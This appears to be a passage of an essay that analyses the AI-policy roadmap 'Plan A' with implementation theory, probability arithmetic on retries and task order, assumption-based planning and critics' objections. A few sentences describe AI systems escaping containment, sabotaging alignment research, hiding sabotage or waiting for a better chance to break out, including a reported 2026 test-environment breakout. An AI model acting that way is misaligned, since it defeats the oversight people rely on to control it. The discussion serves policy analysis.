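| Up to two attempts at each agreement | 6% |
| Up to three attempts at each agreement | 57% |
| Ten packages of seven, each with an 80% chance | 11% |
| Each agreement cuts the chance of refusal at the next one by a tenth | 12% |
| Dropping all but ten of the agreements | 11% |

Persistence helps so much because it improves the odds of every agreement. Three independent attempts cut the chance of a final refusal from 20 percent to 0.8 percent, and 70 risks of that size are bearable.

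Packaging means settling several matters in a single decision. If seven separate agreements each have an 80 percent chance, the chance that all of them go through is only 21 percent, so a package helps if it has a better chance than that. It often will, because the parties can trade concessions. An airline that dislikes hiring rules might accept them in exchange for a hangar. But one item that nobody can accept could block the other six.

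A bandwagon starts when each agreement makes the next one more likely, perhaps because nobody wants to be the last to join. This is the shared-cause effect from the chain calculations, except that someone creates it on purpose. It also works in reverse, because an early refusal gives everyone else an excuse to refuse.

Reducing the policy means giving up the parts that need the most agreement. The nuclear test ban of 1963 is an example. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating since 1958 but couldn't agree on how many inspections they needed to tell underground explosions from earthquakes. They left underground tests out of the ban and signed within weeks. The treaty ended their tests in the atmosphere, which had been spreading radioactive fallout, but the two superpowers went on testing underground for more than 25 years. A smaller policy is more likely to happen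 but would achieve less, so a planner has to estimate both how likely it is and how much it would achieve.

### How much of this is evidence?

The planning scholar Ernest Alexander raised a more basic problem in *Improbable Implementation* (1989). The probabilities have no empirical basis. Raising the guess for each step from 80 to 99 percent makes complete success about three million times as likely, and we can't tell which guess is closer from a project that ran only once. Alexander concluded that the "proof" that programmes are improbable depends on the assumptions and computations behind it.

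He also found that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. Multiplying the probabilities of approval suits a project where each body decides once, independently, and any refusal is final, but few programmes work that way. Ernest Alexander suggested that success may even require organisations to depend on one another. One reason might be that a department is less likely to veto a project if it will need a favour later.

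This criticism also applies to Bowen's optimism and to every figure in the table of tactics. The figures show which tactics have large effects if the assumptions hold, but not how often programmes succeed. O'Toole also complains that in the original book Pressman and Wildavsky told a gripping story and then fitted a theory to it. If so, the Oakland case can't also be used to test the theory.

Comparisons between programmes are better evidence. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, Sabatier (1986) reviewed 24 studies that used a checklist he developed with Daniel Mazmanian. The checklist includes the number of veto points, which are places where somebody can block the programme. California's coastal commissions were better at protecting scenic views than at getting the public onto beaches. They had all the legal power they needed to protect views, but opening a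 beach took the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. The same people ran both efforts at the same time, which makes the comparison fairly convincing, though opening beaches may also have been harder for other reasons. Sabatier was assessing his own checklist, as he admits, but he and Mazmanian had chosen only seven of the 24 cases.

Sabatier also found that researchers had been judging programmes to be failures too early. Most studies followed a programme for four to six years. Over ten years, some apparent failures looked better, including American federal aid for teaching disadvantaged children. Early evaluations had found serious faults, and the programme's supporters used those findings to get stronger rules and build more political support. So a programme can recover from an early failure if its supporters remain, learn what went wrong and have time to try again.

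### Trying again in the five-step example

So far, each probability in the five-step example has covered all attempts at that step. Suppose instead that it covers only the first attempt, and that anyone who fails a step can try it once more.

| Step | One attempt | With an independent second attempt | With a second attempt half as likely to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Political will | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
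| 2. International agreement | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3. Working verification | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| 4. Alignment research | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 5. Safe move to more capable systems | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| **All five** | **10%** | **46%** | **23%** |

If a step has probability p of succeeding, allowing an independent second attempt multiplies the whole plan's chance of success by 2 − p. A second attempt at securing political will therefore raises the plan's chance from 10 percent to 15 percent, while a second attempt at the last step raises it only to 12 percent. Other things being equal, a planner who can retry only one step should choose the one most likely to fail.

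The last column is more realistic than the middle one, because whatever caused the first failure is usually still there. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that no available technology can do verification, and that otherwise each attempt has a 7 in 8 chance of success. The first attempt still has a 70 percent chance overall. But in two-thirds of the cases where it fails, verification is impossible, so a second attempt has only a 29 percent chance. Two attempts bring the step to 79 percent, instead of the 91 percent expected if the attempts were independent, and no number of attempts can bring it above 80 percent.

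Before counting on a retry, a planner should ask what will be different the second time. A new president, a new design or a frightening crisis can occasionally give a second attempt better odds than the first. Talks on a nuclear test ban had dragged on for four years when the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the superpowers close to nuclear war, and they agreed on a treaty less than a year later.

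Time also limits a second attempt. Plan A depends on the 2028 US presidential election, and according to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI systems will have fully automated AI research by the end of that year. If he is right, a campaign that loses in 2028 can't wait for the next election in 2032. Its second attempt would have to go through Congress, or through a president who changes course after taking office, and would have to succeed within months, whereas the American education programme had a decade.

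Later steps have their own time limits. If a second round of alignment research takes five more years, the agreement has to last that long, and Plan A's own estimate implies about a 72 percent chance that it would. The fourth step's chance of success is then 77 percent instead of 84. The fifth step may allow no second attempt, because developers who have lost control of a superintelligent system can't start again. With independent retries at the first four steps and none at the fifth, the plan's chance of success is 39 percent.

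Retries are easiest at the start of the plan, when failure means a lost vote or a broken-off negotiation. This helps somewhat, since half of all attempts at the five-step plan fail at the first step. But advocates can try again only if they haven't used up all their money and credibility on one bill.

### Which step should come first?

When a plan needs every step and the steps can go in any order, their order affects how much money and time people waste if the plan fails, but not the plan's chance of success.

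Suppose a plan requires two tasks that each take 10 units of effort, and the team stops if the first one fails. One task has a 90 percent chance of success and the other has a 40 percent chance. If the team starts with the riskier task, it goes on to the second 40 percent of the time, so the average effort is 14 units. If it starts with the safer task, it goes on to the second 90 percent of the time, so the average is 19 units. The plan succeeds 36 percent of the time in either order.

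Costs matter as well as odds. Let task A cost a and succeed with probability p, and let task B cost b and succeed with probability q. Starting with A costs a + pb on average, and starting with B costs b + qa. A should go first if

a + pb < b + qa

which rearranges to

a / (1 − p) < b / (1 − q)

The rule is to divide each task's cost by its chance of failure and start with the task that has the lowest result. In the example, this gives about 17 for the doubtful task and 100 for the safe one, so the doubtful task goes first. If the doubtful task cost 100 instead of 10, its result would be 167, and the safe task should go first even though it is less likely to fail. The rule works for any number of tasks, because swapping two adjacent tasks that are in the wrong order always lowers the expected cost.

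People often start with the easy tasks instead, because these give them something to show their backers, while a doubtful task could fail and end the project. Astro Teller, who runs Alphabet's research laboratory X, uses the example of a team that wants a monkey to recite Shakespeare on top of a pedestal. He says the team should train the monkey first, because anyone can build a pedestal.

The rule assumes that doing one task doesn't change another's chances, which is often false in politics. A bandwagon works best when the most willing parties join first, but under the testing rule negotiators would begin with the most reluctant. They can combine the two approaches by sounding out the reluctant party in private, which takes little effort, and then collecting public commitments, starting with the most willing parties. If the reluctant party firmly refuses, the negotiators find out before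 they run a public campaign.

The rule also doesn't account for the effects of finished tasks if the plan stops partway. A task that is useful by itself can be worth doing early even if it is nearly certain to succeed, and one that does harm by itself should wait until the remaining tasks look likely to succeed.

### Testing late steps early

The steps of an AI roadmap mostly have a fixed order. For example, inspectors can't enforce an agreement before it exists. But people can often find out whether a late step is feasible long before they reach it.

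In 20 percent of the example's worlds, no available technology can verify an agreement. In the version with harmful stages, an agreement without verification scores −20. The governments reach an agreement 30 percent of the time, so if a programme of tests could identify these worlds before the governments sign, it would prevent an unenforceable deal in 6 percent of all attempts. That would raise the plan's expected value from 3.4 to 4.6, a gain of about a third, without changing the chance of complete success. Engineers who learned of the problem early might also have time to solve it, which would raise the chance of success too.

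Tests like these cover only part of a step. A laboratory test can show that a monitoring device resists tampering, but not that China will let an inspector install it. Even if the technology were good enough, the devices in the example would still fail one time in eight.

An early test can also mislead. In the summer of 1958, before the test ban talks opened, scientists from both sides met in Geneva and concluded that a network of roughly 170 stations could monitor a ban. Data from American underground explosions that autumn showed that small tests were harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The American government had to raise this during the talks, and the Soviet side suspected a trick. It was still better to find out then than after signing a full ban. The United States also funded research on detection, including satellites that could spot nuclear explosions.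 It launched the first pair in October 1963, the month the partial treaty came into force.

For alignment research, the early test would be to have today's AI systems do safety research with safeguards in place and check how much of it is sound. Success would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a more capable system might be better at hiding sabotage. Failure would be more informative, because if researchers can't get trustworthy work out of systems they can still contain, they have little reason to expect it from stronger ones. The fifth step is the hardest to test because its difficulty comes from going beyond the systems people have experience with.

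### Assumption-based planning

Planners at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for plans that have to survive surprises. They were helping the US Army think 30 years ahead, and the collapse of the Soviet empire had shown that a plan built on one expected future could fail. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the method's five steps.

1. **Find the important assumptions.** An assumption is a claim about the future that the plan rests on. It is important if the plan would have to change significantly were the claim false.
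2. **Find the vulnerable ones.** An assumption is vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers.
3. **Define signposts.** A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption getting weaker or stronger.
4. **Define shaping actions.** These are meant to stop an assumption from failing, or to make it fail if that would be welcome.
5. **Define hedging actions.** These prepare the organisation for the failure of an assumption. Planners find them by imagining a world in which it has already failed.

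Planners must complete the first two steps of Assumption-Based Planning before the others, but can take the last three in any order. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the method with the example of a dinner date at a restaurant. Repairing an unreliable car beforehand is a shaping action, because it makes a breakdown less likely. Asking whether a neighbour's car will be free on Friday is a hedging action, because it would reduce the disruption if the car broke down. According to Dewar, shaping actions are usually easier to think of, so a list of precautions may well include too few hedging actions.

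The method doesn't require probabilities, and Dewar says it isn't based on how likely a plan is to succeed. This makes it useful where Ernest Alexander's criticism is strongest, because a planner can see that an assumption is both essential and shaky without knowing whether its probability is 0.4 or 0.7. The planner still needs probabilities to decide whether the plan is worth attempting or which of two hedges to fund.

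Dangerous assumptions are hard to find because they tend to be the ones nobody has written down. Late in 2000, Dewar's team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company seemed to assume the boom would continue indefinitely. The head of planning was surprised but agreed to consider a downturn, and the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

A plan can also create new assumptions. Dewar imagines a company that responds to a cheaper rival by building a novel kind of factory, and then depends on prompt deliveries of equipment and steady interest rates. Similarly, Plan A allows far more chips, and then relies on the assumption that governments would destroy them if the deal collapsed. A list of only the dangers that Plan A was written to address would leave out this assumption.

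There is little proof that the method works. Dewar concedes that nobody can directly count the surprises it has prevented. The main evidence in the 1993 report is that planners found it useful, and they might think so even if it did them no good. But the method takes little more than some meetings, and its main product is a list that outsiders can check and add to.

### Plan A's assumptions

The table applies the method to four assumptions behind Plan A. The entries are suggestions, and somebody who knew Chinese politics or chip design well could improve them.

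| Assumption | What could break it | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedging action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public alarm leads to restraint | Voters prefer a national AI project | A leading candidate promises to take over the AI companies | Brief both campaigns on a joint slowdown | Write safety rules that would bind a government project too |
| China wants a deal | China catches up, or doesn't fear falling behind | Chinese models match the best American ones for six months | Share evidence that the dangers threaten China as well | Pass American rules that are useful without China |
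| Monitoring devices are ready in time | Cheats can defeat them | Outside testers still beat every design a year before the planned signing | Pay rival teams to build and attack devices now | Prepare cruder checks, such as restricting data centres to serving customers |
| Contained AI systems can do alignment research | They escape or sabotage the work | A weaker system gets past its guards | Spend more on guards and monitoring | Agree in advance on a lower ceiling |

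Dewar and colleagues warn that a signpost must be unambiguous and must not be deliberately misleading. Two of these signposts could fail that test. If China kept its best models secret, American officials could believe the US was still ahead when it wasn't. A breakout by a weaker AI system would be a clear warning, but the absence of one is weak evidence of safety, because a misaligned system might be waiting for a better opportunity.

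The third row has the best case for acting immediately, because none of the work needs China's permission or a new law. Engineers could start building the devices and finding out what is wrong with them. Rodriguez and Cox also call for tools that let auditors inspect a data centre without reading customers' private data, and for companies to set up divisions to do this work.

Under the testing rule, this work should come early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testing the devices takes 5 units of money and effort and has a 20 percent chance of showing that verification is impossible, while negotiating an agreement takes 50 units and has a 40 percent chance of failing. The ratios of cost to chance of failure are 25 for testing and 125 for negotiating. Testing first costs 45 units on average and negotiating first costs 53, even before counting the harm of an agreement that nobody can enforce.

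Working devices might also make an agreement more likely. A government that doubts it could catch cheating has a good reason not to sign, and a demonstration would reassure it more than a promise to invent something later. If a tested device raised the chance of an agreement in the five-step example from 0.6 to 0.7 and the chance of working verification from 0.7 to 0.8, the whole plan's chance of success would rise from 10 percent to 13 percent. The gain is modest because devices don't help with political will or alignment.

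One objection is that China may suspect American-designed equipment of hiding tools for spying or sabotage. Publishing the designs and inviting Chinese engineers to attack them would help, but doing so would also reveal weaknesses to potential cheats. The best answer would be devices that stay secure even when everyone knows how they work, and engineers would find out through early testing whether they can make them.

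### Regulating at home first

Kokotajlo's revised order for Plan A puts American regulation, which needs one government, before a deal with China, which needs two. In Bowen's terms, the plan starts with a reduced policy and tries to build a bandwagon from there.

Starting with one country is a smaller change to the plan than it sounds. In the deal Rodriguez and Cox describe, each country would regulate its own companies and the others could check, without a global regulator. The United States would therefore need its own rules and regulators whether it started before or after the deal, and Congress and the courts could start arguing about them now. The deal would also begin with two countries and later add the others that have major AI programmes or make parts of the chips, so starting with one country extends the same approach.

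The main advantage is that some value remains after a failure. Suppose the 0.5 for political will in the five-step example consists of a 0.625 chance that the United States wants a slowdown and a 0.8 chance that China does, given that the United States does. If only complete success counts, the plan is worth 10.1 points. If the United States also passes its own rules as soon as it wants a slowdown, and those rules are worth 10 points by themselves, the plan's value rises to 15.3, because the rules stay in force in the 52 percent of cases where the United States acts but a later step fails.

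Going first may also make China less willing to sign. In this example, the chance of an agreement could drop from 0.6 to about 0.25 before the new order became worse than the old one. But that result depends on the invented score of 10 points for acting alone. If acting alone scored −10 because it handed the lead to a less careful rival, the plan would be worth only 4.8. The choice between the two orders depends mostly on whether American rules would do good without China.

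Kokotajlo thinks they would, because he expects China to slow down too. That is plausible for a while. But if China didn't slow down at all, a United States with a six-month lead could work at half speed for only about a year before China caught up. China would then take the lead, though it would have nobody to copy from. American rules might therefore give the United States a year or two to persuade China, depending on how much China relies on American work. If China refused at first, American diplomats could repeat the offer after an election, an accident or a change of mind in Beijing, with the rules still in place.

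The United States could also make its restraint conditional. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the country would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did the same, and the partial test ban followed within two months. An AI law could work similarly, with limits that tighten if China adopts matching ones and loosen after a fixed period if it doesn't. This would give China a reason to respond. But it would also commit the United States to resuming a race its own government had just called too dangerous, and Beijing might doubt that the United States would follow through.

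Kokotajlo compares an AI deal to nuclear non-proliferation because in both the leading power restrains itself to get an agreement. Biological weapons are a closer precedent for acting at home first. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme without waiting for other countries, and less than three years later the Soviet Union and many others signed the Biological Weapons Convention. This approach succeeded in getting signatures but didn't stop the Soviet Union from cheating. A president would take the same risk by regulating American AI companies and then accepting a Chinese promise to match them before anyone had devices that could check it.

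## Is a plan with a low chance of success worth pursuing?

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A gives a 5 to 20 percent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, which has about the same odds. These numbers can make the plan seem not worth pursuing.

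The conclusion doesn't follow, because the numbers describe the plan and not the effort. Nobody working on Plan A can decide that it will happen. A think tank, a donor or a junior official can at most make it slightly more likely, and what matters to them is how much that slight change is worth:

gain from effort = change in the chance of adoption × (value if adopted − value otherwise) + side effects − cost

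"Value otherwise" means the value of whatever happens if governments don't adopt the plan. Side effects are everything else the effort does, good or bad. The cost includes whatever the same people and money could have achieved elsewhere.

This formula includes only how much effort changes the plan's chance of adoption. Suppose two plans are equally valuable, but effort can raise the first plan's chance from 10 percent to 11, while the second plan's chance will stay at 60 percent whatever anyone does. The first plan is a better use of time.

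Suppose, as an invented figure, that the chance of catastrophe without Plan A is 50 percent, and that a campaign raises the chance of adoption from 10 percent to 10.5. With Kokotajlo's 15 percent for the risk that remains under the plan, the campaign cuts the total risk by

0.005 × (50 − 15) = 0.175 percentage points

or about 0.18. That sounds negligible, but in a world of 8 billion people it is equivalent to 14 million lives. If the campaign took 1,000 people five years, each year of work would save 2,800 lives on average.

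The half-point is the least reliable number here, because nobody can observe a change that small and an advocate who needs a large answer can assume a larger one. The plan's starting chance gives some guidance about what size of change to assume. If a good campaign raises the odds of adoption by a tenth, a plan at 50 percent gains 2.4 percentage points, a plan at 10 percent gains 0.9, and a plan at 1 percent gains only 0.1. A very low starting chance is therefore a bad sign, but 10 percent isn't low enough to rule a plan out.

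Events can also change the chance of success much more than campaigns do. In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke out of its test environment, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. By early August, according to the host of a Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo had raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 percent, which is six times the gain from the invented campaign, and had cut his estimate for the default race, Plan D, from 30 to 20 percent.

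One reason to work on a plan that is unlikely to succeed is to have it ready if conditions change. thezvi compares the situation to January 2020, when hardly anyone would have predicted lockdowns or trillions of dollars in emergency payments. He argues that planning for them then would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have called it crazy. If a crisis makes governments willing to act for a few months, they will probably choose from plans that already exist.

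### Which worlds does the effort change?

The 35-point difference between 50 and 15 probably overstates the benefit of campaigning for Plan A. Kokotajlo's 15 percent assumes that governments adopt the plan, and governments that would do so are unusually sensible and might have handled AI better than average without it. A campaign also changes the decision only when it is close, and a government that barely agreed to the plan may carry it out grudgingly. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that he expects researchers to solve alignment only "if we do Plan A really well".

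Suppose that in those close cases the risk is 40 percent without the plan and 25 percent if it is adopted grudgingly. The same half-point increase in the chance of adoption then cuts the total risk by 0.075 percentage points, less than half the first answer. This correction applies to nearly every estimate of this kind, but people seldom make it.

Both risk estimates, with and without the plan, also have to come from the same person. A sceptic who sees only a 5 percent chance of catastrophe by default needs their own estimate for the world with Plan A, perhaps 3 percent. Comparing their 5 percent with Kokotajlo's 15 percent would wrongly suggest that the plan triples the danger. With the sceptic's own estimates, the half-point would remove just 0.01 points of risk, which the plan's restrictions on research and computing power could easily outweigh.

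Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is closer to Plan A's position if superintelligence is likely by 2030 and closer to its critics' if AI is a normal technology, and he is unsure which is true. thezvi, who expects superintelligence soon, agrees that Plan A would be a very large mistake if superintelligence weren't coming before 2050.

Someone in Buterin's position can still calculate whether the plan is worth adopting. If adopting it gains 35 points when superintelligence is near and loses 5 points when it isn't, adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance that superintelligence is near exceeds 12.5 percent. If the loss is 20 points, the threshold rises to about 36 percent. So a person can be quite doubtful that superintelligence is near and still favour the plan, but only if they think the loss would be small if it isn't. thezvi doesn't think the loss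 would obviously be small.

### Side effects and better uses of the effort

When a plan will probably fail, its side effects can easily be the largest term in the formula, though advocates tend to treat them as minor. The invented campaign changes whether governments adopt the plan in only 0.5 percent of worlds. In the 89.5 percent where they still don't adopt it, all of the campaign's effects are side effects. If the campaign raises the risk in those worlds from 50 percent to 50.2 percent, it adds 0.179 percentage points to the total risk, which is just enough to cancel the gain.

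Pursuing a plan that is unlikely to succeed could also do harm. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique Plan A while it was being written, thinks its talk of a race with China reinforces a harmful story. He would rather deny the premise, since a country that loses control of its AI hasn't won anything. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo may be right. The team had used the race framing because policymakers in Washington already think that way. 1a3orn worries more broadly that trying for the plan would miss its goals and also destroy other things worth having.

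Good side effects matter just as much. If the campaign persuades some governments to slow down a little instead of racing, or gets engineers to start on verification, it reduces the risk even if the world never adopts Plan A. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander recalls that Kokotajlo's most memorable reason for publishing the plan was to provide a floor for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where that leads and whether it is as good as Plan A. This helps even if no government adopts the plan, provided people read it.

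The result can also reverse if the same effort would do more good elsewhere. Suppose the campaigners could raise the chance of a domestic rule on AI companies by 5 points, and the rule would cut the risk from 50 percent to 45. That would remove 0.25 points of risk, compared with 0.175 for Plan A. The rule would reduce the risk far less than the treaty would, but the campaigners can raise its chance of passing by ten times as much.

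### Changing the plan to improve its chances

Effort can also go into redesigning a plan so that more people will accept it. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, criticised economists for recommending whichever policy had the largest total benefit. Zeckhauser's alternative is to choose the policy with the highest value of

P(B) × T

where T is the total net benefit and P(B) is the chance of adoption, which depends on who gains, who loses and by how much. This is a special case of the gain formula, for a single proposal that has no side effects and leaves things as they are if it fails.

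Zeckhauser reviewed ten American environmental laws and proposals from 1970 to 1977. Their supporters often couldn't tell until the last moment whether they would pass, so it was usually too simple to call a measure "politically infeasible", as if it had no chance. Every bill that passed tried to reduce the costs for somebody, and those that failed did less of this on average. Proposed taxes on lead and on sulphur emissions would have put heavy costs on a few industries and spread the benefits thinly, and both failed. A law on strip mining passed on the fourth attempt, after its sponsors had limited it to coal and the copper companies had stopped objecting. Ten cases can't show that the concessions were decisive, and the strip-mining law also had the support of a new administration.

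By this standard, full research transparency looks likely to hurt Plan A's chances. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says it would dramatically cut AI companies' profits compared with a race. Those companies are few, rich and well organised, which makes them the kind of losers Zeckhauser worried about. Suppose the full version has a 5 percent chance of success and would cut the risk by 35 points, while a version in which only auditors see everything has a 10 percent chance and would cut it by 25. The expected reduction is 1.75 points for the full version and 2.5 for the weaker one. One of Plan A's authors told a commenter that they had recommended full transparency because it was the best option, and that it was viable if enough people pushed for it. That may be so, but in this example Zeckhauser's rule would favour the weaker version unless that push raised the full version's chance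 above about 7 percent.

Passing a law is also only the first step. Zeckhauser suggests multiplying the chance that a measure passes by the chances that officials implement it and that it survives in court. Friedman complains that Plan A has a president rapidly compelling AI companies to obey, when Congress controls the money, courts decide property claims, states influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. A concession that helps at one step may hurt at another. For example, vague wording may win votes but give a court grounds to strike the law down.

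Zeckhauser describes a device that could help people who disagree about the future. Suppose a regulator thinks a new standard will cost a factory $1 million and the company thinks it will cost $5 million. Both can accept a rule that relaxes the standard if the cost turns out to be $3 million or more, because each expects to be proved right.

Buterin proposes something similar for AI. Supporters and opponents of a slowdown would agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25 percent or a super-pandemic, and would become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred by a certain date. thezvi likes the idea but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would honour it, given how many supposed red lines AI developers have already rushed past. Zeckhauser's related condition was that everyone must trust the later assessment to be fair. The triggers would also have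 to occur early enough for a slowdown to help, and mass unemployment might come only after AI had become too capable for that.

### Ask for the whole plan or start small?

If one proposal fails, its supporters may be able to try another. Suppose an ambitious plan has a 10 percent chance of success and is worth 100 points, a modest one has a 50 percent chance and is worth 40, and governments will adopt only one. With a single attempt, the modest plan is better, with an expected value of 20 points against 10. With two attempts in quick succession, it is better to propose the ambitious plan first, which gives 10 + 0.9 × 20 = 28 points, than the modest plan first, which gives 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 25.

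The answer changes again if the second proposal would lose more than about 23 percent of its value during the delay. In that case, the modest plan should go first. Zeckhauser derives the general rule that the ambitious plan should go first when attempts take few resources and are close together. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have a reason to propose something modest first, although they are often the ones who most want the ambitious plan.

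A modest plan can also be a step towards the ambitious one. In one of Zeckhauser's models, doubling the size of a step makes opponents four times as likely to stop it. If a reform attempted all at once has an 80 percent chance of being stopped, each half attempted separately has a 20 percent chance. Attempting the halves one after the other secures 72 percent of the benefit on average, compared with 20 percent for attempting the whole reform at once.

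That enormous difference depends on the assumptions that each step delivers its share of the benefit and that nobody can take it back. Whistleblower protection and government expertise fit these assumptions fairly well. An agreement without verification doesn't, and neither do the extra chips behind the dry tinder objection, because stopping after that half could be worse than never starting.

### The case against big plans

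Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects to this kind of planning. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes the criticism at length. Krier accepts that people should prepare, but distinguishes the strategies governments usually draft, which keep many options open, from step-by-step plans reasoned from first principles. Krier thinks step-by-step plans are poorly suited to a subject as broad as AI and the economy. In Krier's view, Plan A stacks highly disputed assumptions "like a highly leveraged bet" and then recommends disruptive measures based on them. Krier prefers the trial and error that societies have always used, with precautions for a narrow set of risks such as biosecurity.

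Krier also points out that a pause at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have left the world worse off, because researchers have learned so much from later models.

The authors reply that Plan A allows trial and error, because it would give developers and governments about ten more years to experiment with AI systems and different rules, compared with a few months at most under the alternatives. Regulators would ban only the most obviously dangerous research, and private companies would try many approaches to alignment. The authors agree about GPT-2, so they would pause AI development only once AI is about as capable as people can control. They also quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are worthless but planning is everything.

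Each side is right about a different stage. If a government needs a year to notice and replace a bad rule, Plan A's decade allows about ten corrections, while a three-month sprint to superintelligence allows none. This is a strong reply, and Krier has no good answer to it unless progress turns out to be slow anyway. Krier does expect slow progress and thinks a sudden, uncontrollable leap to superintelligence is unlikely. But governments can't use trial and error to get to the decade of experiments in the first place. One commenter noted that mandatory transparency would itself be a very big change made up front, so a reader could fairly say that the plan commits to too much in advance. Plan A's authors had called that criticism a misrepresentation, but the commenter thought it was mostly an ordinary disagreement.

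The complaint about stacked assumptions also groups assumptions the plan depends on with ones it doesn't. Krier, for example, doubts that the American economy will grow by 50 percent in 2032. thezvi also finds the growth figures optimistic, but doesn't think slower growth would change the recommendations much. An assumption like that makes the story less likely without making the plan worse. But without the assumption that AI progress will be very fast, most of the case for the plan disappears.

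### What small steps require

Krier's position has a precedent in *The science of "muddling" through*, by the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959), which established the phrase "muddling through" in the study of government. The article describes two ways an official might set policy on inflation. The first official ranks every relevant value, lists every possible policy from strict central control to a completely free market, and works out which one achieves the most. The second aims mainly to keep prices level, ignores most other values for the moment, and compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one.

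Lindblom thought the first method was impossible for complex problems and that the second was better than it looked. An official can use the results of past steps to predict roughly what another small step will do. Mistakes are usually small, and the next step can correct them. People who disagree about ultimate values can often agree on a particular change.

Change made in small steps need not be slow. Travelwest's *No. 94 Incrementalism (or muddling through)*, a briefing on the theory, covers Lindblom's later argument that a fast sequence of small changes can achieve more than an occasional large one. Lindblom also didn't rule out large changes. *Skilled Muddling* (2024) quotes his 1979 view that improving policy usually means practising incrementalism more skilfully "and turning away from it only rarely".

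Superintelligence could be one of the rare cases. Muddling through works when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that alignment lacks reliable, fast feedback because developers can't simply test for some catastrophic failures. Officials who take small steps also assume the problem will stay roughly the same while they learn. If AI systems were doing most AI research, one round of cautious rule-making could last longer than the whole move to superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that people who say they will muddle through should try describing what that would look like, and he suggests it might look like the disaster in his team's earlier scenario.

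None of this applies to most of AI's effects on society. Policymakers get plenty of feedback from schools, hospitals and labour markets, and a bad policy in one city rarely destroys anything permanently. Lindblom's method suits those problems well, and would still do so during Plan A.

### Institutions and resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, propose an alternative that is more ambitious than muddling through but doesn't depend on a treaty. They consider AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects. They would reform institutions and build society's resilience, or its ability to withstand and recover from harm. They say resilience is the most neglected defence against AI's dangers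 and must become central.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Even if AI finds promising drugs quickly, patients still have to wait years for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues want to ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, while some people simply conclude from the delay that AI won't change much.

Kapoor and colleagues are surprised that some of the AI industry's harshest critics share its view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and therefore focus on slowing AI down as the main way to keep people safe. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but they object to treating the status quo as a goal in itself. That objection hardly applies to Plan A, in which only 8 percent of Americans still have jobs.

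The gain formula shows why resilience is attractive. Better defences against pandemics or cyberattacks are useful whether or not China signs a treaty, so their value isn't multiplied by a small change in the chance of one. In the earlier example, lowering the risk by 0.2 points in worlds without Plan A would do slightly more good than campaigning for the plan.

Resilience could remove a large part of the risk if most of it comes from terrorists and accidents, but stronger hospitals and power grids may only delay a catastrophe if most of it comes from AI systems that outthink everyone. Buterin supports a similar programme of secure hardware, pandemic defences and reliable public information because these are worth having whatever happens. thezvi agrees that they are good, but doesn't think they would be enough against superintelligence.

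There is some evidence about how soon that could matter. Kapoor and colleagues tested leading AI agents on open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is wise because such results can go out of date within months.

### Testing a policy with a story

Plan A says rival proposals should face the same examination as its own. The method, which the AI Futures Project calls scenario scrutiny, is to try to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better, repeatedly asking what happens next and whether everyone is acting on their incentives. If no such story seems possible, the policy has a serious problem.

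One of the project's examples is liability, which would make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Suppose that in 2027 an American company is using an AI system to do its research 50 times as fast, without knowing whether the system is aligned. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. The American company may lose control of its AI if it continues, but it will lose its lead if it stops. A liability law passed in 2026 might have prevented some reckless products, but it doesn't help much with this decision, because a company that lost control of a superintelligence would not be sued for it.

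A supporter of liability can answer that the law was meant only to reduce ordinary misuse, not to stop a race. The AI Futures Project accepts this. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a story in which the policy matters, then asking how likely that story is and how contrived its events are. This is another form of the gain formula, because it means estimating the share of worlds in which the policy would change the outcome.

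Passing the test doesn't show that a policy is good. The project compares the test to asking builders for blueprints, which exposes impossible designs without proving that the others are worth building. Writing a story can also make its author too confident, just as detail led the Istanbul forecasters to overestimate the likelihood of an invasion. And real leaders don't always follow their incentives. One reader thought a televised insult could massively shift American AI policy while leaving the country's incentives basically the same.

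Kokotajlo would like governments to go further and hold war games in which someone is assigned to make the plan fail. His example on Lawfare is the Battle of Midway in 1942. In a Japanese rehearsal, the officer playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and wrecked the Japanese force. The planners dismissed this result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming. The Americans did know, and they sank four Japanese aircraft carriers. Anyone testing a policy they already like could just as easily explain away a flaw that the test reveals.

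### Hopes and forecasts in the same story

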